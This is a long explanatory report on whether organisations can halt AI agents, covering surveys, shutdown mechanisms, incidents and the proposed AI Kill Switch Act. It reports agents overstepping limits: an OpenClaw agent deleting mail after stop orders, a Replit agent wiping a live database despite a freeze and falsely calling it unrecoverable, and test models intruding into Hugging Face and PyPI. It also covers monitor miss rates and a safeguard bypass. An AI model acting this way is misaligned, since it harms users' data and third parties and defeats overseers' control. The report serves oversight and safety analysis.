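In its first report, Kiteworks also forecast how many organisations would have kill switches by the end of 2026. It found that 34% planned to add one. It then assumed that organisations carry out 60–70% of their security plans, a rate it called historical but did not source. At 70%, the share with a kill switch would rise from 40% to

40 + 0.7 × 34 = 63.8,

or about 64%.

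The second survey's 30% is less than half of what Kiteworks had forecast for 2026, although at least six months of the year remained. Kiteworks understated the shortfall when it scored its own forecast. It listed "60% lacking" as the projection for 2026, but that was the share it had measured in late 2025. It had projected that 26% to 36% would still lack a kill switch. The two samples differ too much to show how far off the forecast was, but nothing in the second survey suggests that companies were on course to meet it.

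### Professionals who don't know how long a halt would take

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern IT systems, asked more than 3,400 people in these fields how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Most (56%) did not know, 32% thought it would take no more than an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer.

Respondents who didn't know how quickly their company could stop an AI agent may still work for one that can. Auditors and privacy staff don't usually run these systems, and a colleague might know the answer. Of the respondents who gave an estimate, about four in five said an hour or less. But uncertainty delays the response in an emergency, as it did for PG&E at San Bruno.

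An hour may also be far too long to stop an agent that can delete a database within seconds, though it is probably fine for an AI tool that drafts marketing copy. ISACA asked about AI systems in general, so its figures cover both.

ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that only 12% of organisations had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, while a further 39% did not know whether they had one. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* reports that only 20% had any such process. If the 20% includes the 12%, most organisations that have a process do test it, and the larger problem is that around 40% have none.

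The European results were similar. ISACA (2026) reported that 59% of its 681 European respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, and 21% said they could do it within half an hour.

The same poll offers little evidence that companies mostly just watch their AI. When asked how people oversee AI, 36% of respondents said that humans approve most of its actions in advance, 26% said that humans review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said that humans step in only when something alerts them. One in five didn't know. About as many organisations therefore relied mainly on prior approval, which can stop an action, as on the other two arrangements combined.

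ISACA has an interest in these results because it sells courses and credentials in AI security and auditing. But it can sell those whether companies are bad at monitoring AI agents or at stopping them, so it has less reason than Kiteworks to find a gap between the two.

### Agents that companies didn't know they had

A company can't shut down an AI agent it doesn't know about. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year, even though 68% were highly confident that they could see which agents they had. Token Security, which sells software for finding and managing the accounts that programs use, commissioned the survey. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 418 IT and security professionals answered it online in January 2026.

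At least half of the respondents must have been both highly confident and recently surprised. The two can be consistent, since a company that has just searched its systems and found ten unknown agents may have good reason to think it now knows about all of them. But the overlap suggests that some companies that said in other surveys that they monitored their agents were monitoring only the ones they knew about.

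Monitoring was also periodic at 59% of organisations. A weekly review may reveal that an agent leaked data, but too late to prevent the leak. By comparison, 66% said they had clear guardrails defining what agents may do. "Guardrails" could mean technical limits or, equally, written policies that can't block an agent. If they are technical limits, more companies in this survey could block an agent than monitored one continuously.

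Fifty-three percent of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had a person review riskier actions. Only 13% reported fully autonomous agents. These answers fit ISACA's finding that prior approval is common, although "review" could also mean checking an action afterwards.

Companies were worse at retiring agents. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning them, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. An unused agent may keep its passwords and access, which an attacker could find and use. An emergency kill switch doesn't help with this, because nothing appears to be wrong.

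In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 65% of organisations reported at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. Of those, 61% reported exposed data and 43% reported disruption to their operations. The Alliance doesn't break these incidents down by whether anyone noticed in time to intervene, which would have been the most direct evidence on the gap between detecting harm and stopping it.

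### Where the 35% figure comes from

Between December 2025 and January 2026, WRITER, which sells a platform for building and supervising AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 other employees. In a press release on 7 April, WRITER (2026) reported that 35% of the executives "aren't very confident" they could "pull the plug" on an agent that was harming the company's finances or reputation. Articles about AI agents often cite this figure as the share of organisations that can't shut down a rogue agent.

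The wording became stronger the same day, when WRITER's blog post *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) said that 35% "couldn't immediately" pull the plug. By late May, *The 35% Problem* (Wondrasek, 2026) said that 35% of organisations "cannot shut down" a rogue agent once they have deployed it. Wondrasek dated the survey to April and May, after WRITER had published it. He conceded that its methodology was unverified, but considered the figure corroborated because Kiteworks had found that 60% lacked a kill switch.

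The original claim is much weaker. An executive who is "somewhat confident" might count as not very confident, depending on the answers WRITER offered. Senior executives are also unlikely to carry out a shutdown themselves, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether it would work. Kiteworks' 60% is the share of organisations without a particular control, so it can't corroborate the 35%, which is the share of executives with doubts.

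The download page for WRITER's survey, *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), says that 23% of executives "can't stop a rogue agent", which sounds closer to the popular claim than the 35% figure does. The 23% might be the share who gave the most pessimistic answer, but WRITER doesn't explain how the two figures are related.

WRITER reports that 36% of the executives it surveyed worked at companies with no formal plan for supervising AI agents, and 35% doubted they could stop one. These similar figures don't show that companies find supervising agents easier than stopping them.

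### When watching is the rarer ability

Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) reports on a survey by Salt Security, a company that sells security for the connections between programs. In the survey, 17.5% of organisations could interrupt agents automatically, and even fewer, 12.5%, fully tracked what their agents did. Both standards are demanding, so a company that tracks most of what its agents do and has a person ready to stop them would meet neither.

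VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed 108 enterprises in three waves and found that monitoring without enforcement was the most common arrangement, according to OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds*. With so few respondents, sampling error alone could shift a percentage by nine points in either direction.

The table shows how much the results depend on the choice of measure. Each figure is the share of respondents who lacked the ability or doubted that they had it.

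| Survey | Watching | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Kiteworks, late 2025 | 42% lacked continuous monitoring | 60% lacked a kill switch |
| Kiteworks, late 2025 | 60% lacked anomaly detection | 60% lacked a kill switch |
| Kiteworks, second quarter of 2026 | 69% lacked behavioural monitoring | 70% or 79% lacked a kill switch |
| WRITER, winter 2025–26 | 36% had no formal supervision plan | 35% were not very confident of stopping an agent |
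| Salt Security, October 2026 | 87.5% did not fully track agents | 82.5% could not interrupt them automatically |

Companies do stop agents eventually. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company. In that survey, 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch, most often because customer data had been exposed. The rate was 81% among companies with the most mature governance, perhaps because they were better at finding faults. In Kiteworks' 2026 survey, 22% of organisations with AI had revised, rolled back or restricted a deployment, but Kiteworks counted only changes made over data security in the past year. Neither survey shows how quickly the companies acted, which matters because halting an agent in the middle of a task requires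 much more preparation than withdrawing a customer-service agent after a week of complaints.

The surveys show that many companies use AI without a prepared and tested way to halt it, and that many of the professionals who oversee it don't know how long a halt would take. ISACA's poll is the best evidence because it is the largest and ISACA sells neither monitoring tools nor kill switches. It is still not established that companies are generally better at watching agents than at stopping them. That result depends on counting any continuous monitoring as detection, and it mostly disappears when detection also requires being able to notice that something is wrong.

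All of these figures are also self-reported. A more convincing study would ask a few dozen companies, without warning, to halt a running agent and would measure how long they took, including the time spent finding the person with the authority to do it.

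## What stopping an AI agent involves

When a company says in a survey that it has a kill switch for its AI agents, it could mean any of several mechanisms, which interrupt different things at different speeds. Suppose a retailer with 100,000 customers assigns an agent to remove duplicate records. The agent can change the customer database and send email. It has started two sub-agents, one to delete duplicates and the other to email customers whose accounts have changed. At 10:00, a badly written matching rule causes the first sub-agent to start deleting real customers' records at a rate of 20 a second. The other sub-agent emails one of these customers each second to say that the account no longer exists. If nobody steps in, the last record will be gone shortly after 11:23.

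With only a log, the retailer depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. Deleting records is the agent's job, so an alert on every deletion would be useless. The retailer needs to know how many deletions to expect. If it knows that about 1% of its records are duplicates, software can raise an alert once the agent has deleted 1,000, which takes 50 seconds. Somebody then has to read the alert, find out who owns the agent and reach a person with the authority to stop it. If that takes until 10:20, the sub-agents will have deleted 24,000 records and sent 1,200 emails. The log will still show which records to restore and whom to write to, provided the retailer keeps it where the agent can't alter it.

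| Means of stopping | Who has to build it | What it interrupts | Time to take effect | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | Whoever runs the agent's software | The agent's next step | Seconds | Commands already sent, sub-agents running elsewhere |
| Halt sub-agents | Maker of the agent's software | Delegated tasks | Seconds | Any sub-agent missing from its records |
| Revoke credentials | Retailer, with the database and email providers | New requests to those services | Seconds to more than an hour | The agent keeps running |
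| Cut network access | Retailer or its hosting company | All traffic to and from the agent's machine | Seconds | Work already queued with outside services |
| Refuse a single action | Retailer or tool provider | That action only | Before the action | Harmful actions that pass the check |
| Restore data | Database provider or retailer | Nothing, since it reverses past changes | Minutes to hours | Sent emails, copies in other systems |

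### Ending the process and its sub-agents

An agent consists of a model and a program around it, often called a harness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how the two work in a loop. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out and passes back the result, and the model plans the next step. The model usually runs on its developer's servers, and the harness on those of the company deploying the agent. Shutting down the harness breaks the loop within a second or so, whatever the model would have done next.

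Killing the harness doesn't cancel a command it has already sent. If the agent has sent the database a single command to delete 5,000 records, the database may finish the job after the harness has stopped. Databases can also group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose the agent merges two customer records by copying the order history from one to the other and then deleting the first. If it does both in one transaction and the retailer kills it after the copying, the database undoes the copying. If it does them separately and is killed at the same point, the customer is left with two records and every order listed twice.

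Sub-agents make the halt harder because they can keep running without the agent that started them. According to *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, part of the manual for the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, typing "/stop" in the chat cancels the agent's work and all its active sub-agents. But if a program sends the ordinary abort request without naming a particular run, only the parent stops. Sub-agents also carry on when their parent finishes normally or runs out of time. In the retailer's case, an abort request that stopped only the parent would leave one sub-agent deleting and the other sending emails.

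Killing the whole program may stop sub-agents only temporarily, because OpenClaw automatically resumes recently interrupted ones when it restarts, even after a hard kill. This is sensible after a power cut, but at the retailer it would restart the deletions. The staff would have to cancel the sub-agents' tasks as well as end the program. If a cancellation is incomplete, OpenClaw reports an error and counts the sub-agents it failed to stop, so an operator knows there is more to do.

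### The OpenClaw inbox of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email and that she could not stop it from her phone (posts reproduced in Willison 2026). She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed, which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness replaced the earlier part of the conversation with a summary to stay within the model's limits, a process called compaction, and the summary omitted her instruction.

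At 6:00 p.m. the Meta AI director asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands to trash her old mail. She ran to the Mac mini computer hosting it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it had not stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host". The only evidence is her own account and screenshots, but she had little reason to invent an embarrassing story about herself. The harm may have been small, because email services usually keep trashed messages for some weeks.

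Her approval rule and her orders to stop were weak for the same reason: both were text for the model to read and follow. A stop command is much more reliable if the harness recognises it and ends the run without relying on the model. OpenClaw already recognised some stop phrases, but apparently not the ones she typed. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), a test version released within days added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and others, and accepted them with exclamation marks. The notes don't mention Yue, though the wording makes a connection likely.

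OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her messages as stop commands. Each works only when it is the entire message, so "stop, those are the wrong emails" would presumably go to the model as one more instruction. The same page's method for ending a background process is to ask the agent to kill it, which again relies on the agent's cooperation. With some outside coding agents run through OpenClaw, a new instruction waits until the current turn ends unless the user cancels the work first.

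None of these changes would preserve an approval rule that a summary leaves out. Yue could have protected her mail more firmly by giving the agent a credential that let it read messages but not delete them.

### Revoking credentials and cutting the network

An agent uses a credential, such as a password, a key or a temporary token, to access a database or an email service. If the retailer revokes the credential, the service refuses further requests from the agent and from any sub-agent that uses the same credential, wherever they run. The retailer has to give the agent its own credential in advance, because if the agent shares a database password with the retailer's website, revoking that password will also shut down the online shop.

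Revocation can be slow, because many services verify a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, issues access tokens that last 60 to 90 minutes by default. If the retailer's agent held a token like this with an hour left at 10:20, it could delete another 72,000 records, leaving 4,000. Entra can also notify participating services of a revocation, which is faster, but the notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, according to Microsoft's documentation. The agent could delete 18,000 records in that time.

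In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, changing a password doesn't close connections that are already open, so an AI agent that is already connected can keep working. An administrator has to close the agent's connections separately or withdraw its permission to delete data, which takes effect from its next command.

Companies can buy tools that make revocation easier. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent a separate identity that an administrator can disable in one place. Okta sells a similar service for agents, and its Universal Logout feature signals connected applications to end an account's sessions. With these tools, staff don't have to search for every password an agent holds. But the tools can't revoke a key that someone pasted into the agent's settings without registering it, and an application that doesn't support the logout signal will keep accepting its old tokens.

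Network isolation means blocking all traffic from the agent's machine, which the retailer can do without the cooperation of each service. The agent then loses access to the database, the email service and usually the model, which runs elsewhere. The retailer can restore the connection just as quickly after a false stop. But if the agent shares a server with the checkout system, isolation stops both, so the retailer has to put the agent on a separate machine beforehand.

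A blocked machine also can't withdraw what it has already handed over. If the second sub-agent has given the email provider 5,000 messages to send during the day, they will go out unless someone cancels them there. The retailer could hold all of the agent's outgoing mail for five minutes. If the agent sends one email a second, a halt would then stop the last 300.

### Refusing an action before it runs

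The retailer would lose far fewer records if a control between the agent and the database could refuse deletions. The simplest form of this inline enforcement is a fixed rule. A limit of 1,000 deletions an hour would stop the sub-agent after 50 seconds, before anyone had read an alert. Checking a count takes almost no time, and false stops are predictable because they happen only when the agent has more than 1,000 real duplicates to delete in an hour.

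A count doesn't show whether an email is true or a command is appropriate. The retailer could ask a person to approve each action, but nobody can review 20 deletions a second, and people who get many requests tend to approve them. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the requests they saw. Many of those requests were no doubt harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often people approved something they should have refused.

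Anthropic's alternative was to have a second model review the agent's actions. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check of the flagged actions reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but the system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because the sample was so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

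If a check wrongly refuses 0.4% of actions, an agent that takes 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, assuming the errors are independent. A wrongful refusal is often tolerable because the agent can try another approach or ask the user. Shutting the agent down at each refusal would be much more disruptive.

Checks also take time and computing power. In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta tested a small model that scans text for hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent. Each check took about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, or roughly nine seconds over 100 actions. This would hardly slow most agents, since their models often take several seconds to choose each action. But it would nearly triple the time per record for the retailer's sub-agent, which deletes a record every 50 milliseconds, unless the checks ran in batches.

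In the same study, that scanner and a second check on the agent's reasoning reduced the share of hijacking attempts that succeeded from 17.6% to 1.75%. They also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 47.7% to 42.7%. A company would probably accept that drop in completed tasks for an agent that reads email from strangers, but it has less reason to accept it for one that handles only internal files.

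These drawbacks can shrink quickly as developers refine the checks. In 2025, the first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen chatbot conversations for help with weapons and similar dangers, added 23.7% to the computing needed and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. A version published a year later added about 1% to the computing needed and wrongly refused about 0.05% of harmless requests. Checks on agents may not improve as fast, because screening conversations for a few forbidden subjects is easier than judging whether a company wants a record deleted.

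### The Replit deletion and restoring data

No such check stopped the agent that deleted a live database on the Replit platform in July 2025. According to SaaStr, a community for software businesses, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr and was using the agent, had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the order was only an instruction to the model. The agent was also working on live data, because Replit used the same database for development and for the published app.

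Lemkin recovered the data that the agent had called unrecoverable, though accounts differ on how. Fortune (2025) reported a manual recovery, but Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces that "the rollback did work". Both could be true if he ran the rollback himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature, but the agent's false claim nearly kept him from using it. A company recovering from an agent's mistake should check its backups directly instead of asking the agent.

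Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, improve rollbacks, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

Separating the development database from the live one is the more important change, because it works even when the model doesn't follow instructions. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. It can still remove a column or table from the development database, and publishing the app applies that change to the live one. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval. The protection covers the databases that Replit manages, but the agent may still be able to change an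 outside database if a user has connected it and given the agent its password.

Recovery can also discard wanted work and disrupt services. The rollback described in The Stack discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Replit now offers daily backups of live databases, but restoring one switches the app to older data and briefly interrupts connected services. Replit keeps the newer data, but the user needs its support staff to get it back.

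The retailer would face the same problem on a larger scale. If it restored last night's backup at 10:30, it would recover all 24,000 customer records but lose every order placed since the backup. Many databases can return to an exact moment, such as 9:59, but the retailer would still lose half an hour of orders. It would be better to restore the old data to a separate copy, use the log to find the deleted records and put only those back. That could take hours, and some customers would be unable to log in meanwhile. The retailer could avoid most of this work with a simple precaution, which is to have the database mark records as deleted and erase them a month later. One command could then undo the damage.

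Restoring a backup would not unsend the 1,200 emails, so the retailer would have to write to those customers again. It would also have to find the faulty matching rule before letting the agent resume. Some agents save rules and lessons from past work, so a restarted agent might load the same rule and begin deleting again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 683 papers related to agents that learn in this way. It finds plenty of work on blocking harmful actions but little evidence on whether a repair removes everything that resulted from the original fault.

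### Which company can stop what

The retailer, which deployed the agent, has the most options. It can shut down the harness, revoke credentials, isolate the machine and decide what the agent may do in the first place. Only the retailer knows that these customers are real and that the deletions are a mistake.

The tool providers control the database and the email service. They can suspend the agent's account even if the retailer has lost control of the agent, and they usually hold the backups. But a provider sees only valid requests from a paying customer, so it has little basis for refusing them unless the retailer has set a limit in advance or the pattern of requests looks like obvious abuse.

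The model developer can refuse to serve the retailer's account, which leaves the agent unable to generate its next step. If the retailer uses that account for all its agents, they will all stop. The developer can't close the database connection or restore a record. If the retailer runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, the developer can't cut off the agent's access to the model.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act similarly divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. It argues that each party already lacks information the others hold, and that agents make this problem worse. The retailer may not know how the model behaves when a conversation grows too long, and the developer doesn't know which records matter.

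The retailer has even less control if its agent deals with agents at other companies. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those where one organisation governs every agent, those where several organisations share rules, and those on the open internet with no common authority. If the emailing sub-agent had asked a courier's agent to cancel deliveries, the retailer could halt its own agents but would have to ask the courier to stop the cancellations.

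### How long the laboratories took in 2026

AI developers know their models better than any retailer does, but in 2026 some were slow to notice and halt models that reached outside systems during tests. In the best-documented case, models in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. The dates below come mainly from two OpenAI publications, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

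| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network | On-call staff investigated and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed tests on 7 July |
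| 9–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Hugging Face ended the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion | It blocked the test completely and told Hugging Face |
| 23 July | – | OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model family |
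| 29 July | OpenAI found another version of the model still running | It shut that version down |

Fortune (2026) gives Hugging Face's dates for the intrusion. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The victim therefore stopped the intrusion about a week before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

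OpenAI's tools had raised an alert 22 days before the company began stopping the tests, so the longest delay came from a decision, not a lack of detection. On 27 June the staff knew only of activity inside the company's own network, and the advice to continue is easier to fault in hindsight. But when a developer pauses an internal test, it loses some computing time and a few days, which is much less disruptive than switching off a product that customers use. Because a mistaken pause would have done so little harm, the threshold for stopping should have been low. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

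OpenAI found the version on 29 July, six days after staff had reported the shutdown complete, which shows that even a developer can lose track of what it has running.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

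Nobody at Anthropic halted these three incidents while they were happening. In one, the model stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had downloaded and run it. PyPI already removed harmful packages regardless of who uploaded them, so it didn't need to know that an AI model was responsible.

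Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company scanned 141,000 records, then widened the search to 481 million and did not find a fifth incident. Monitoring inside AI laboratories has had other gaps. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, from a test in which it had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

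Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic temporarily paused some training and external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its in-house tests of them. OpenAI went further on 25 July, when it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

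## Laws that would require an AI kill switch

OpenAI and Anthropic paused their own models in July 2026, but no US federal law required them to have the ability to do so. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to have it and let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July.

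### Who would need a switch

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, or a product that includes one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

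Most companies that deploy agents would have no duty under the bill. A retailer that runs an agent on its own customer database doesn't offer the agent to anyone else, so the bill would not require it to be able to stop the agent. A software company that builds an agent on another firm's model might have to comply, but only if it sells access to the agent and earns $500 million from it. A developer that only publishes its model for download may not be covered either.

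The bill would require the companies it covers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) also lists the ability to throttle, or slow, a system. But in the bill's text, throttling is one of several milder measures that DHS must consider requiring, along with disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

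The bill doesn't require anyone to test the kill switch. DHS would check a shutdown only after it had ordered one and the company had confirmed that it was done. DHS would also publish standards for shutting systems down, but companies could ignore them. Another clause excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a developer could find out during an emergency that its switch didn't work and owe no penalty if it repaired the switch within a month. Owners of process plants, by contrast, have to test their automatic shutdown systems at set intervals. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). That bill might add a similar requirement.

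### What counts as a loss of control

DHS could order a company to act once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
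- A loss-of-control scenario occurs.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill's examples are a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model).

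This definition has no minimum level of harm. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to repair a program, and the agent instead rewrites the test so that the program passes. Nobody intended that goal, so the developer would arguably have to report it to DHS within 15 days of learning about it. Developers could send DHS so many trivial reports that its staff miss the serious ones. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would decide which incidents count, but the bill's text lets CISA redefine only the companies and systems.

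In another respect the definition is probably too narrow. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast points out, the intrusion at Hugging Face, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill, began inside one of OpenAI's tests and involved an unreleased model. DHS might argue that the test ended once the models escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as something done in a controlled environment, but it would have to argue this during an emergency. The dates help explain the mismatch. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced in Congress* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

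### Orders, appeals and penalties

Before issuing an order, DHS would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then report to Congress.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, which would stay in force meanwhile. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, but the penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day. At the $20 million maximum, a company that had only just met the revenue threshold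 would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days.

The bill would not require a company to use its kill switch before DHS orders it to. The longest delay at OpenAI in July came from a decision to let a test continue, and the bill would leave such decisions to the company.

The sponsors argue that AI now carries out financial transactions and cyber operations, and that stopping it should not depend on a developer's goodwill. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that backs the bill, says developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers. If he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build good switches, so his argument supports having a switch more than it supports a legal requirement.

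As of late November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. But President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

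### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government had already forced a developer to switch off two models without a law of this kind. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

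The government did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains the likely one. US export rules cover technology as well as goods, and they treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), it had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

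Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible but uncertain. When a customer uses a hosted model, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American online software. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover remote access.

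The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right, but if it was, this was a false stop that affected customers worldwide.

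Anthropic worked with the government instead of suing. On 26 June, the government let a limited group of vetted users use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

Anthropic needed only hours to stop the models because it ran them on servers it controlled or rented, so a law requiring a kill switch would have changed little. A more selective switch would have let Anthropic keep the models available to Americans, but Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality.

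Lieu's office says his bill addresses the June case, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". But the bill's covered incidents don't include researchers getting past a model's safeguards in a test, so DHS probably couldn't have ordered the June shutdown under it. The Commerce Department could still have ordered it, because the bill doesn't limit the department's use of export controls.

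### Who decides, what stops and on what evidence

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified.

Lieu's bill concentrates the decision in one department, DHS, which would judge the evidence, issue the order and hear the first appeal. The bill does not require any outside assessment. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to provide meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal days before the June letter. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism.

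It is less clear what a company would have to switch off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single off switch, because powerful systems run across many computers. The bill doesn't define "shut down", so an order might apply only to public access, or also to the developer's internal use and to copies that cloud companies run for the developer. Shutting down a model everywhere would halt every agent that relies on it, including those working properly, and could leave some of their tasks half finished. Suspending one account would usually be a better response to a single misbehaving agent.

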